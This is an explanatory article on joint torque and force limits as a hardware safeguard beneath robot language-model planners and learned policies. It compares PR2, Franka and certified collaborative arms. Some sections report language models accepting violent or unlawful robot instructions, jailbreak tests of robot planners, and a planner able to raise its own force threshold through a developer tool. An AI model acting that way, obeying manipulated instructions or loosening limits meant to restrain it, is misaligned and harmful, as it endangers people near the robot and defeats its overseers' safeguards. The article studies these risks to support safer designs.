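# Force and torque limits in robot joints as a safeguard beneath learned controllers and planners

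## What a torque limit below the planner is

A joint torque limit is the largest turning force, in newton metres, that the drive of a robot's joint (its motor and the electronics that feed it current) will produce, whatever command it receives. Makers of robot arms set these limits partly to keep the arm from damaging itself. They can also protect people, and that use has become more interesting as the software that commands the joints has changed.

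Learned models now control the movements of many robots. A language model may break a spoken request into steps. A learned policy, which is a controller trained from data or by trial and error, turns camera images and joint readings into motion commands. These models can misread a scene or a request and send the arm a command that no engineer thought to forbid. A torque limit in the joint applies to every command, including that one. It restricts how hard the joint can push, but the robot can still do harm within the limit.

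### From "hand me the cup" to a motor current

Robots with learned controllers and planners usually have several layers of control, with slow layers above fast ones. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes current humanoid designs that place a vision-language layer above a learned whole-body controller, and others that use networks to go directly from language to joint actions.

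Suppose somebody says "hand me the cup" to a humanoid robot built by Figure. According to the company's *Helix*, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) runs seven to nine times a second. It takes in the camera image, the wrist and finger positions and the words, and outputs a single list of numbers that represents the goal. A much smaller network, the learned policy, combines the latest list with fresh images and outputs, 200 times a second, where the wrists, fingers, torso and head should go. Together, the two networks form a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. The controller in *NebulaVLA* (2026) is slower, running at about 20 Hz (cycles per second) beneath a planner at about 10 Hz.

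A robot can receive commands faster than its policy can react to a change. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which describes a Google model that runs mostly in a data centre, reports a delay of about 250 milliseconds between an observation and the commands based on it. The robot still receives 50 commands a second, because each pass through the network produces a batch. In *Language-Forcing* (2026), which describes a humanoid policy with a delay of 91 milliseconds, the robot executes 20 commands at 50 Hz before requesting more, so the policy replans every 0.4 seconds. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 40 centimetres in that time, following commands computed from an old image. If someone reaches for a cup earlier than expected, the policy cannot respond until the next batch.

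The policy's output for the cup only specifies where the hand should be. A motion controller has to turn that into joint angles and then into torques. *StairVLA* (2026) does the angle step with inverse kinematics, the geometry that finds a set of joint angles to put the hand at a given position and tilt. In *HWAM* (2026), a whole-body tracking controller adjusts the target motion to the body's actual motion and passes the result to the joint servos. A typical servo commands torque in proportion to the difference between the target and measured angles, plus the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity.

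Under that proportional rule, a harmless-looking command can produce a dangerous force. If a person's forearm blocks the hand, the gap between the commanded and measured positions keeps growing, and the controller commands more and more torque. Without a torque limit at a lower level, the force grows until something moves or breaks. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces, so nobody can judge safety from positions alone.

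The joint drive is the last layer. A well-documented example is an arm that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) first showed in 2003. DLR's *LWR III* lists three control rates: 1 kHz for the motion of the hand in space, 3 kHz for each joint and 40 kHz for motor current. According to the STIFF project, a European research project, a central computer does the 1 kHz work and a signal processor inside each joint does the 3 kHz work. According to DLR's account of the joint electronics, the joint processor calculates a current command every 330 microseconds and sends it to a separate motor processor, which runs every 25 microseconds.

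If the shoulder needs 20 newton metres to lift the arm and the cup, and its gear multiplies torque a hundredfold, the motor must supply 0.2 newton metres (these are round numbers for illustration). A motor that produces 0.1 newton metres per ampere needs 2 amperes to do this. Capping the current therefore caps the torque, though only approximately because of friction in the gear. Firmware on the motor drive or joint controller, below the robot's main computer, applies the cap.

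Robots differ in how far down the control stack the learned part reaches, and this is changing. Zhang and colleagues found that learning methods for contact tasks mostly output positions, forces or stiffness settings and leave raw torques to a conventional controller. The policy in *Opt2VLA* (2026) commands contact forces as well as motions. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes a research arm that accepts joint torques directly from an outside computer, a thousand times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a neural network trained on human motion, which issues joint-level actuator commands at 1 kHz, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code in the middle of the stack. Any safety limit in such code is lost when the code is replaced, unless somebody rebuilds it elsewhere. This is a good reason to put the limit in the drive, which stays the same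 when a company swaps one policy for another.

### Torque, force and lever arm

Force is a push in a straight line, in newtons. A one-kilogram bag of sugar presses on a table with about 10. Torque is a turning effort about an axis, and what connects the two is the lever arm, the distance from the axis to the line along which the force acts:

force = torque ÷ lever arm

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives a maximum torque of 87 newton metres for each of the first four joints of its FR3 arm and 12 for each of the last three. Ignoring gravity and the other joints, 87 newton metres produces about 109 newtons of force at 0.8 metres from the axis, roughly the weight of an 11-kilogram load. At 0.1 metres, it produces 870 newtons, more than the weight of most adults. Even a wrist joint, limited to 12 newton metres, can press with 240 newtons on something 5 centimetres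 from its axis, over twice the shoulder's force at 0.8 metres.

So the places to worry about are often close to the joints. A pinch point is a place where two robot parts, or a robot part and a fixed object, can close on a body part. The crook of a robot's elbow is a pinch point with a short lever arm. The gap between the robot's hand and the edge of a kitchen table is another, with a long lever arm for the shoulder and a short one for the wrist.

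Whether a body part can move away from the robot matters as much as the force. The current standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, distinguishes two kinds of contact on this basis, as the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions explains. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps the person or body part and keeps pressing. In transient contact, the robot only pushes the person or body part, which can move away, so the impact is brief. An annex to the standard gives limits for both (ISO, 2025).

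The two kinds of contact need different protection. When the robot clamps a person's hand against the table, the arm has almost stopped, and the force settles at whatever the joints can sustain, which is roughly torque divided by lever arm. In a brief blow, the force depends mainly on the arm's mass and speed and on how soft the two surfaces are, so a moving arm still hits even if its motors are switched off.

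### Three things called a "torque limit"

"Torque limit" can mean the motor's physical rating, a clamp in ordinary software, or a certified safety function. Data sheets do not always specify which.

The physical rating describes what the motor and gears can deliver or survive. Much of it depends on heat, so many motors can briefly exceed their continuous rating before they overheat. The rating is not based on how much force a person can safely withstand.

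A clamp is a line or two of code. If the command is 60 newton metres and the setting is 30, the drive produces 30. Similar checks on other quantities often run on the robot's main computer. StairVLA's real-robot tests limited every policy compared to 5 centimetres of hand movement per step and 25 degrees per second at each joint. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to moving policies from simulation onto hardware, recommends that code between the policy and the motor driver reject commands that are not finite numbers, clamp joint targets, cap the change per step, and go to a safe state if commands stop arriving. These checks are easy to add and worth having, and they stop most of the silly commands. But they are ordinary code that reads its thresholds from an ordinary settings file, and a wrong value, a bad update or a memory fault can remove the protection without anyone noticing.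 UniLabSim warns against copying joint ranges by hand.

A certified safety function does a similar job, but engineers build and assess it to a stated reliability, so that a single fault does not silently disable it. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades this reliability by the probability of dangerous failure, using performance levels from a to e. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms for work near people, claims level d for the functions in its *Safety Functions Table*. The table also shows that a useful limit need not be one fixed torque. The user sets a maximum force at the tool and elbow, and the safety system continuously calculates how much torque each joint may produce to stay within it. This is the lever-arm calculation in reverse, repeated as the arm changes shape. Universal Robots notes that the three wrist joints may exceed the force limit if the user disables a separate function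 for wrist clamping torque.

A torque limit that protects the gearbox can be far too high to protect a person. The gearbox limit depends on the strength of the teeth and shafts, and it must be high enough for the robot to do its work. DLR's arm has a maximum reach of 936 millimetres and a maximum payload of 14 kilograms. Holding that load at full reach would take about 129 newton metres at the shoulder, not counting the weight of the arm. A sensible limit for protecting the machine would be higher than that, yet 129 newton metres already produces nearly 1,300 newtons at a pinch point 10 centimetres from the axis. Franka Robotics says of the checks behind its research interface, "Internal supervision only prevents self-damage."

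Lowering the torque limit helps only up to a point. Suppose a designer wants no more than 150 newtons (an arbitrary figure) at that same pinch point. The joint may then produce only 15 newton metres, and a sizeable arm will sag under its own weight. The designer can instead limit only the external torque, which is the part that goes into contact. It is estimated by subtracting the effects of gravity, friction and the robot's own motion from the measured joint torque. A fact sheet from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) on the earlier Franka arm lists measured joint torque and estimated external torque as separate signals. The estimate is wrong if the robot has the wrong weight for the cup.

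### What else a designer can limit

Torque is one of several quantities that a drive or safety controller can hold down.

| Quantity | What a limit on it bounds |
|---|---|
| Joint torque | How hard a joint can push, and so the clamping force at a known lever arm |
| External torque | The push on whatever the robot touches, without the share that carries the arm |
| Force at the tool or elbow | The clamping force at those points, in any pose |
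| Speed | How fast a part arrives, and how far it travels before it can stop |
| Momentum (mass times velocity) | The total shove that a moving arm can deliver in a blow |
| Energy | The work a blow can do on the body: squeezing, bruising, breaking |
| Power | How quickly the joints can feed energy into the arm or into a person |
| Position | Where contact can happen, and which pinch points can close |

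A torque limit does not replace the other limits in the table, because an arm can build up speed while its torque stays within the limit. If a joint applies 10 newton metres through one radian (about 57 degrees), with nothing to slow the arm, the arm gains 10 joules, about as much energy as a one-kilogram weight gains in a one-metre fall. Universal Robots says that, of its safety functions, the joint speed limit has the most influence on how much energy passes to a person on contact. It recommends the momentum limit for transient impacts, while its *Configurable Safety Functions* describes the force limit as being for clamping situations.

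Some force limits work by detecting excess force and then stopping the arm, which keeps moving while the electronics respond. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that torque or force monitoring therefore normally needs safe speed monitoring as well, along with safe position monitoring so that builders can define and limit the areas in which the arm works.

Energy is harder to limit at a single joint, because it depends on the motion of the whole arm. Zhang and colleagues describe "energy tanks", a running budget in the controller that caps how much energy the robot may put into an impact. The budget usually runs in software above the drives, so it shares the weaknesses of other software at that level.

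Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the arm's safety system does not protect the end effector (the gripper or other tool at the arm's tip) or monitor how it functions. An arm handing someone a cup could stay within every limit in the table while its gripper closes on the person's thumb with as much force as the gripper's own electronics allow.

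## Robots directed by language models: what goes wrong above the joints

Limits in the joints matter largely because the models that direct robots do not always recognise danger. Researchers have been testing this ability since at least 2024. Scores have risen quickly, but the models still fail far more often than engineers would accept from a safety function.

### Tasks a robot should refuse

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Andrew Hundt and co-authors tested language models on the kinds of decisions a robot's planner has to make around people. To look for discrimination, one part of the study used existing methods for connecting language models to robots. The researchers described people with different characteristics and had the models decide, for example, how close the robot should stand, what facial expression it should show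 and how it should act in a rescue. The models treated some groups worse than others, for instance labelling "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy.

The researchers also gave the models freely worded instructions, and the models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful ones, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A force limit would not prevent this, because a robot needs only a few newtons to move a walking stick out of its owner's reach.

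Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones probably refuse more of the same instructions in chat. That may not help much when a model controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that language models' refusals in chat do not carry over to robot control.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind publishes ASIMOV, a series of tests of physical-safety judgement. The first edition came out in March 2025 with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which also tried out "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules for a robot's model to follow. The test consisted of questions about pictures and written scenarios, some of which came from real injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics*, the score was the share of yes-or-no answers that matched human judgements of what is safe.

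A model can answer such questions well and still direct a robot badly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a broader second edition, ASIMOV-2.0. Its three parts cover the risk and severity of injuries, dangers that develop during a video, and the constraints of a particular robot body, such as its reach or a force limit. The model receives these constraints as written instructions, so the third part measures how well a force limit works when it is only written in the prompt.

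Language models did poorly at directing robots in 2025. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all violated constraints at least 30% of the time when they had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together. Jindal and colleagues also found that models did worse with images and video than with text, and that small models and models given less computing time typically did worse. Both weaknesses matter in practice because a robot needs quick answers about what its cameras show.

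Newer models do much better. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, released in July 2026, is a planner that watches the scene, breaks a request into steps and hands each step to a vision-language-action model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe two safety tests of it, one of how well a model keeps to physical constraints while reasoning and one of how well it detects people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review on the blog of a company that sells customer-service software, lists the scores that Google published for its own planners and for two general-purpose models:

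| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 was a leading laboratory's latest robotics model for about four months before its successor replaced it. As a planner, it followed safety instructions less than half the time, so being the latest model from a leading laboratory was not enough reason to trust it to keep people safe.

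Even the best figure in the proximity column amounts to seven errors in a hundred. At that error rate, a robot that met people 20 times a day would get one or two of those meetings wrong every day. Performance level d, by comparison, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. Utomo also notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one camera frame per second, so a person walking at 1.4 metres per second could go from outside the one-metre zone to touching the robot between two frames.

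Google released another edition, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside ER 2. It tests the planner's actions as well as its knowledge. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner must refuse tasks that break operating constraints, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoid giving the vision-language-action model tasks it probably cannot do, and ask a human when an instruction or scene is unclear.

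People can also manipulate these models into actions that they should refuse. The newest edition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak (November 2026), measures resistance to this, but press reports give different results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises Google's newest robot system, and 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, relaying Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% on 1,500 prompts. By those figures, Argon would have failed on about 18 prompts and ER 2 on about 400. Infobae adds that nobody outside Google has verified the results.

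### Unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar wording

A planner that judges a situation correctly still depends on the vision-language-action model below it to produce the right motion. Google measured how well ER 2 could direct different helpers in a task. Utomo reports a score of 74.0% when the helper was a person operating the robot remotely and 60.0% when it was a vision-language-action model on a real robot. Utomo attributes the difference to people filling in what the instruction leaves out and recovering from bad grasps. A vision-language-action model is less able to do either, and some of what it misses may be about safety.

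Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why safety lags in these models. First, the training data contain few recorded failures and near misses involving contact, so a policy has seen many successful grasps and hardly any trapped fingers. Second, the models misjudge where a force limit applies and how much tolerance it allows. If told to press no harder than 5 newtons on a cable, the policy has to find the cable in the image and relate the number to a hand motion, and it can get either step wrong.

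Researchers at Robocurve tested robots with dangerous instructions. In one test, a baby doll lay beside a baguette and the robot was told to stab whatever was not the bread. The robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images, according to *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV that relays the British outlet Metro. Both percentages depend on Robocurve's choice of tasks and threshold. The increase is more worrying, because a dirty lens or a badly lit kitchen can also degrade a robot's images.

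Some instructions can lead to harm even though nothing in their wording sounds dangerous. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) is about this kind of implied harm in instructions to vision-language-action models. Another of Robocurve's tasks was to put a can of something flammable on a hob. The danger in "Put the can on the hob" depends on what is in the can and whether the hob is on, and a filter that checks only the words cannot detect either.

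Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgement do not show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 based on a longer sequence, spread over 844 visual scenarios. They also prepared 40,000 examples for training models to behave more safely. Such training may well help, and Google already reports gains from a method that checks the robot's reasoning while it acts. According to Infobae, safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby, but a robot could still fail often after improvements of that size.

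### The argument for a limit in the joints

The case for putting a limit below all this software has four premises:

1. A torque limit works without any understanding of the command.
2. Its bound holds for every command, including those that nobody foresaw.
3. Engineers can test it without testing the model.
4. It stays in place when a company updates the model.

If all four premises are true, the limit restricts how hard the robot can push even when the model has failed in a way nobody predicted. Each premise is roughly right but needs a qualification.

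The drive caps sensible and absurd commands in the same way, but the engineers who chose the limit assumed that the arm would touch certain parts of a person's body, at certain distances from the joint, with a certain tool. If the robot later picks up a screwdriver, the drive enforces the same limit, although the reasoning behind it no longer applies. If the limit is on external torque and the higher-level software supplies the weight of the load, an error in that weight also affects the limit.

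The torque limit holds for every command that passes through the drive enforcing it, but it does not cover everything that a series of permitted commands can do. The arm can build up speed, as the 10-joule example showed. It can also keep pushing for an hour, because a simple torque limit does not restrict how long the arm pushes. A two-armed robot can hold a person between its hands with each arm inside its own limit. A push that is tolerable because the person can step back becomes clamping when a second arm is behind them.

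An engineer can test a joint's torque limit by placing a force gauge where a hand might get trapped, commanding far more torque than the limit allows, and reading the gauge. The number of tests depends on how many joints, poses and pinch points matter, which is manageable. Nobody can list all the sentences and scenes that a language model might encounter, so testers can only take a sample. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 1,500 prompts would therefore show a failure rate below about 1 in 500. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

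Engineers calculate a safety function's reliability from the known failure rates of its parts and from how the parts check one another, rather than by running it for millions of hours. No comparable method exists for a neural network with billions of parameters. The gauge test has gaps, though. Engineers must repeat it after fitting a longer gripper, which changes the lever arms, and they must test impacts at the highest speed the drives permit, whatever speed the current policy normally uses.

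**Updates.** The premise about updates may be the most practical of the four, because companies change models often and a change can greatly affect safety. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes tests in which four language models directed a humanoid under five numerical safety rules based on ISO standards. Over 40 sessions, mostly in text with a preliminary repeat in simulation, the minimum level of safety depended on the model family. A company that swaps models can therefore end up with a less safe robot without changing the written rules. Swapping is also becoming easier. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says Google's on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

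Replacing the model doesn't change a limit set in the drive, but that limit may no longer be suitable. Google's earlier models moved only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table, while Gemini Robotics 2 also makes it walk and crouch. Someone who chose arm limits for a robot standing at a table had no reason to consider the robot walking into people. A more capable model also gives the robot's owner a reason to raise the limit, so that the robot can lift heavier things.

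### Whether the upper software can change the limit

All four premises assume that the limit is out of the model's reach, which depends on how the robot is built and configured. Hansen and Xu explain that developers can give ER 2 low-level control interfaces as "tools", and that the model can call any function a developer defines. If a developer adds a function that sets the force threshold, because some jobs need more force, the model can raise the limit that was supposed to restrain it. Even without malice or manipulation, it might do so because a jar lid will not turn.

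The same thing can happen without such a function. If the robot's main computer sends the limits to the drives at start-up, over the same cable as the motion commands, any program with access to that cable may be able to send different ones. That could include code that a model writes and runs on the main computer. Makers of robot arms differ in how they protect the setting. A buyer should ask about this protection before relying on the limit, because a torque limit that the planner can change is not independent of the planner's software.

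A safeguard can also depend on the model to trigger it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an approach that runs from reasoning about the meaning of a task down to "triggering low-level physical safety sub-systems" when needed, for instance to avoid a collision. Parada says that ER 2 can call a safety tool that stops the robot if someone comes too close. These features are useful, but unlike a torque limit that is always active, a stop that happens only when the model calls for it is no more reliable than the model's ability to notice the person, even if the brakes are excellent.

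### Harms that need little force

A force limit leaves many dangerous actions possible, because some objects do harm with hardly any push behind them.

A held knife is the clearest case. Skin gives way to pressure, which is force divided by area. In round, illustrative figures, a robot's padded fingertip pushing with 50 newtons over one square centimetre exerts a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. A blade pushed with the same force, touching the skin along 20 millimetres with an edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide, exerts 250 newtons per square millimetre, which is 500 times as much. Lowering the limit does not solve this. At 1 newton the blade would still exert ten times the pressure that the fingertip did at 50, and a robot needs about 1 newton just to hold up a 100-gram knife. The safety rules in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* do not cover this either, because they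 are numerical thresholds. The study leaves rules such as not handing over a tool blade-first to future work.

A robot can burn someone with hot liquid while moving slowly and smoothly and applying little force. Jindal and colleagues use the example of handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. A full cup weighs only about 3 newtons. A robot may also stop pouring too late. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 identifies when an event happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second and the robot stops 0.96 seconds late, another 48 millilitres go into the cup or over the edge.

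When a robot drops something, the energy of the fall comes from gravity, so joint limits don't reduce it. A five-kilogram box that falls one metre lands with about 49 joules, nearly five times the energy in the earlier example of the swinging arm. A strict limit can even make things worse, because an arm that reaches its torque limit while holding a load will sag, and a gripper with too little force will let the load slip. Failed grasps are still common. According to Google's own figures, which Utomo reproduces, the Apollo 2 humanoid successfully picked things up from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. Some of the failures were probably drops.

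Limits in the drives cannot stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine. A tablet weighs less than a gram, and the arm's torque, speed and energy are the same whether or not the tablet is the right one. Preventing the mistake requires a safeguard specific to the medicine, such as a barcode check, a locked dispenser, or a person who reads the label.

Better judgement in the model would help with all of these harms, and so would simple physical measures. A lid on the cup and a sheath on the knife work whatever the model outputs, as long as the robot cannot remove them. An employer or a household can also choose not to let the robot handle knives or medicines at all.

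### How Google divides the work

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the vision-language-action model to two other systems. An embodied reasoning model, such as ER 2, should judge whether an action makes sense and is safe. "Hardware-specific safety-critical low-level controllers" should handle collision-free motion and the amount of force, so that the vision-language-action model is not the last check on force.

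Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. The comparison is fair for a robot that pushes too hard, since a torque limit can limit the force when the model fails to. But physical safeguards can't stop a robot from handing over the wrong tablet, so preventing that error depends on the semantic and operational ones.

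The same page says that the models should stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model card, tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A strict reading would exclude many of the homes and workplaces for which companies are developing such robots, because a strong arm that malfunctions near a person can injure them.

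Jindal and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They write that closing the gaps they found will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, which would make the model's judgement a safety function with a performance level. That seems distant, given how many tests it would take. For now, Google says it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that users are responsible for using the models and any equipment safely. Whoever builds or installs the robot has to supply the low-level controllers Google recommends, and the limits in them.

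## How the PR2, the Franka arm and certified collaborative arms enforce limits

Robot makers have built limits beneath the planner for years, in different ways. The PR2, a two-armed research robot that Willow Garage released in 2010, trims excessive commands and keeps moving. The Franka arm, which many laboratories use to test learned policies, aborts the motion if a command breaks certain rules. Factory arms made for work near people have certified safety functions, which usually stop the robot.

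### From current to torque

An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current in its windings. The gearbox multiplies that torque, and friction takes a share:

joint torque = current × torque constant × gear ratio − friction

If friction takes 4 of the 20 newton metres from the illustrative motor described earlier, the joint pushes with 16.

Friction opposes motion in either direction, so it can also work against a person. Someone trapped by the joint who tries to push it back has to overcome the motor's 20 newton metres plus 4 of friction. A current cap that nominally limits the joint to 20 newton metres therefore lets it push with 16 and resist with 24.

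The clamp is one step in a loop that the drive repeats thousands of times a second. The higher-level controller commands a torque, the firmware converts it into a target current, and the clamp reduces that target if it is above the maximum. The drive then measures the actual current and adjusts the voltage until it matches the target. When the clamp has reduced the target, the arm keeps operating with less torque than the controller commanded.

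The order of these steps matters because if the firmware clamps the request first and then adds 15 newton metres to hold the arm up, the joint can exceed its limit by that much. The controller sending the requests also has to account for the clamp. Many position controllers add up past errors, so they push harder the longer an error lasts. When a person blocks such an arm, the sum keeps growing even though the clamp limits the torque, and the arm may lunge once the person moves away. The usual remedy is to stop adding errors to the sum while the clamp is active.

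### The PR2: limits that tighten

The PR2's documentation, *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, uses "effort" to mean torque at a turning joint or force at a sliding one. Its simplest rule clamps the effort a controller can command. In its example, the limit is 30 newton metres in either direction, and the software truncates any larger command to that value.

Two further rules tighten the limits as the joint approaches its maximum speed or the end of its range:

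maximum effort = −k_v × (v − v_max)

maximum speed = −k_x × (x − x_soft)

Here v is the joint's speed, v_max is its speed limit and x is its position. The soft limit, x_soft, is a little short of the mechanical stop. The constants k_v and k_x set how steeply the limits tighten. The software first calculates the permitted speed, then uses either that or the ordinary speed limit, whichever is lower, as v_max in the effort formula.

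Suppose the effort limit is 30 newton metres, as in the documentation. The other values are made up: a speed limit of 2 radians per second, a soft limit at 2 radians, k_v = 20 and k_x = 10. A faulty policy commands 200 newton metres towards the soft limit.

| Position (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Permitted speed (rad/s) | Effort the joint produces (N m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
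| 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the formula would permit 40 newton metres, so the plain clamp limits the effort to 30. In the fourth, the joint is moving faster than is allowed that close to the soft limit. The negative effort brakes it, even though the policy is still commanding 200 newton metres in the opposite direction.

This works well against a runaway joint but does less for a trapped person. If someone's arm blocks the joint and stops it, as in the first row, the joint pushes with its full 30 newton metres. A lower speed limit would help a little. A stationary joint far from its soft limit can produce at most k_v × v_max, so reducing the speed limit from 2 to 1 radian per second would reduce the clamping torque from 30 to 20 newton metres.

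The scheme does not account for gravity. If the joint needs 15 newton metres to hold the arm up near the soft limit, the formula allows only 10 at 1.95 radians, so the arm sags to 1.925 radians, where the formula allows 15.

The effort limit is an attribute in the file that describes the robot's joints. This was a sensible design for a research robot used by engineers, but any person or language model that can edit the file can raise the limit.

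### The Franka arm: limits that abort the motion

Franka Robotics sets recommended and necessary conditions for commands to its arm. The arm adjusts the commanded trajectory to meet the recommended conditions, but if a command violates a necessary condition, the arm reports an error and aborts the motion.

The necessary condition for torque commands is that no joint's torque may change faster than 1,000 newton metres per second. The arm accepts 1,000 commands a second, so each may differ from the last by at most 1 newton metre. Going from zero to the maximum torque therefore takes at least 87 milliseconds in the first four joints and 12 in the last three. This catches a policy that suddenly outputs nonsense, but a policy that increases the torque smoothly can still reach the maximum.

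Franka Robotics' software library includes optional functions that smooth a researcher's commands to fit the limits before the arm receives them. According to Franka Robotics' *Class Robot*, rate limiting for torque commands is off by default. The same abrupt command can therefore lead to a gentler movement or an aborted one, depending on whether the researcher's code turns rate limiting on.

Like the PR2, the Franka arm permits less speed near the end of a joint's range, but the formula has a different shape:

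permitted speed = √(2 × deceleration × distance to the limit) − offset

The square root appears because a joint that slows at a constant rate needs four times the distance to stop from twice the speed. For the first joint, the deceleration is 6 radians per second squared and the offset, which acts as a margin, is 0.66 radians per second. The permitted speed starts to fall from its maximum of 2.62 radians per second about 0.9 radians before the position limit. It is 0.44 radians per second at 0.1 radians from the limit and reaches zero 2 degrees before it.

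Unlike these rules, the arm's contact thresholds let it respond when it touches a person. They apply to the estimated external torque at each joint and the estimated external force at the hand. Above a lower threshold, the arm reports a contact to the controlling program and keeps moving. Above an upper threshold, it treats the contact as a collision and stops.

The program that moves the arm can also change these thresholds with Franka Robotics' *setCollisionBehavior* command, which is sent over the ordinary network connection outside the real-time control loop. Researchers choose very different values. *IROS2022 collision experiment data* (2022) compared ways for an arm to react to a collision, using thresholds of 10 newtons and 3 newton metres. Some published code for the Franka arm sets the threshold at 100 newton metres for every joint, which is more than any of its motors can deliver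 and would probably never stop a slow clamp.

According to Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3*, the arm has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints, but its certified safety functions for movement cover only position, speed and distance. Of the collaborative methods, Franka lists monitored stops, hand-guiding, and speed and separation monitoring, but not power and force limiting. The research interface cannot control the arm while a certified limit on the hand's position or speed is active, which makes those limits less useful for learned policies. It can control the arm while the limits on joint angle and joint speed are active, so a laboratory can at least keep a certified joint speed limit beneath a policy.

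### Estimating torque and measuring it

A drive already measures its motor's current, so it can estimate the joint's torque without extra parts. The estimate is less accurate because the gearbox lies between the motor and the person, and gear friction changes with temperature, speed, load and wear. The motor's magnets also weaken as they warm up, so the same current produces less torque.

SEW-EURODRIVE, a German maker of industrial drives, sells a collision detector that compares a robot's actual behaviour with a physical model's predictions. The company's *Starting up collision detection* describes the model's torque values as good if they differ from the real ones by less than 50% in normal operation, and tells users with larger discrepancies to check their friction model. If a joint needs 40 newton metres for a movement and the model is off by half, the unexplained 20 newton metres would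 correspond to 200 newtons at a pinch point 10 centimetres from the axis.

A joint torque sensor avoids most of this error because it is on the output side of the gearbox. It is usually a metal part that twists very slightly under load, with strain gauges that turn the twist into an electrical signal. However, its zero point can drift with temperature or shift after a hard knock, and sideways loads can affect the reading. If the sensor reads 3 newton metres too low, the robot underestimates a contact force by about 4 newtons at 0.8 metres from the joint axis and by 30 newtons at 0.1 metres.

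Other makers measure force and torque at the tip of the arm. Universal Robots' *UR10e* gives the accuracy of the sensor at the tool flange, where the gripper attaches, as 5.5 newtons and 0.5 newton metres. The sensor is good for pressing a part into place, but it measures only forces applied beyond it, so it can't detect a hand caught in the crook of the elbow. A joint sensor can detect contact anywhere further out along the arm, unless the force points straight at the joint's axis and so produces no torque about it. Other joints then have to detect the contact.

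Whichever method a maker uses, finding the external torque still requires subtracting the effects of gravity and the arm's own motion. A sensor improves the measurement but not the model used for this subtraction. But a current clamp needs only a working current measurement and a rough friction estimate, so it is a sound bottom layer even in an arm with many sensors.

### What users of certified arms can set

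Users can set limits to suit the job on arms from Universal Robots, Doosan Robotics and Hyundai Robotics.

| Maker | Force, power and momentum | Joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots | A limit for each, along with speed, stopping time and stopping distance | Limit on the wrist joints, which the user can switch off |
| Doosan | A limit for each, along with speed and collision detection | No setting in the limits menu, but a violation always cuts motor power |
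| Hyundai | Acts on power and force through joint torque, and on momentum through joint speed | A limit that restricts the torque of the axes |

Hyundai Robotics' *Joint limit functions* describes the function closest to the joint torque limit in this reference. The function's stated purpose is to reduce the force and pressure on an operator in a collision. According to Doosan Robotics' *Robot limits and safety*, the user can choose the type of stop for most violations, but not for joint torque violations.

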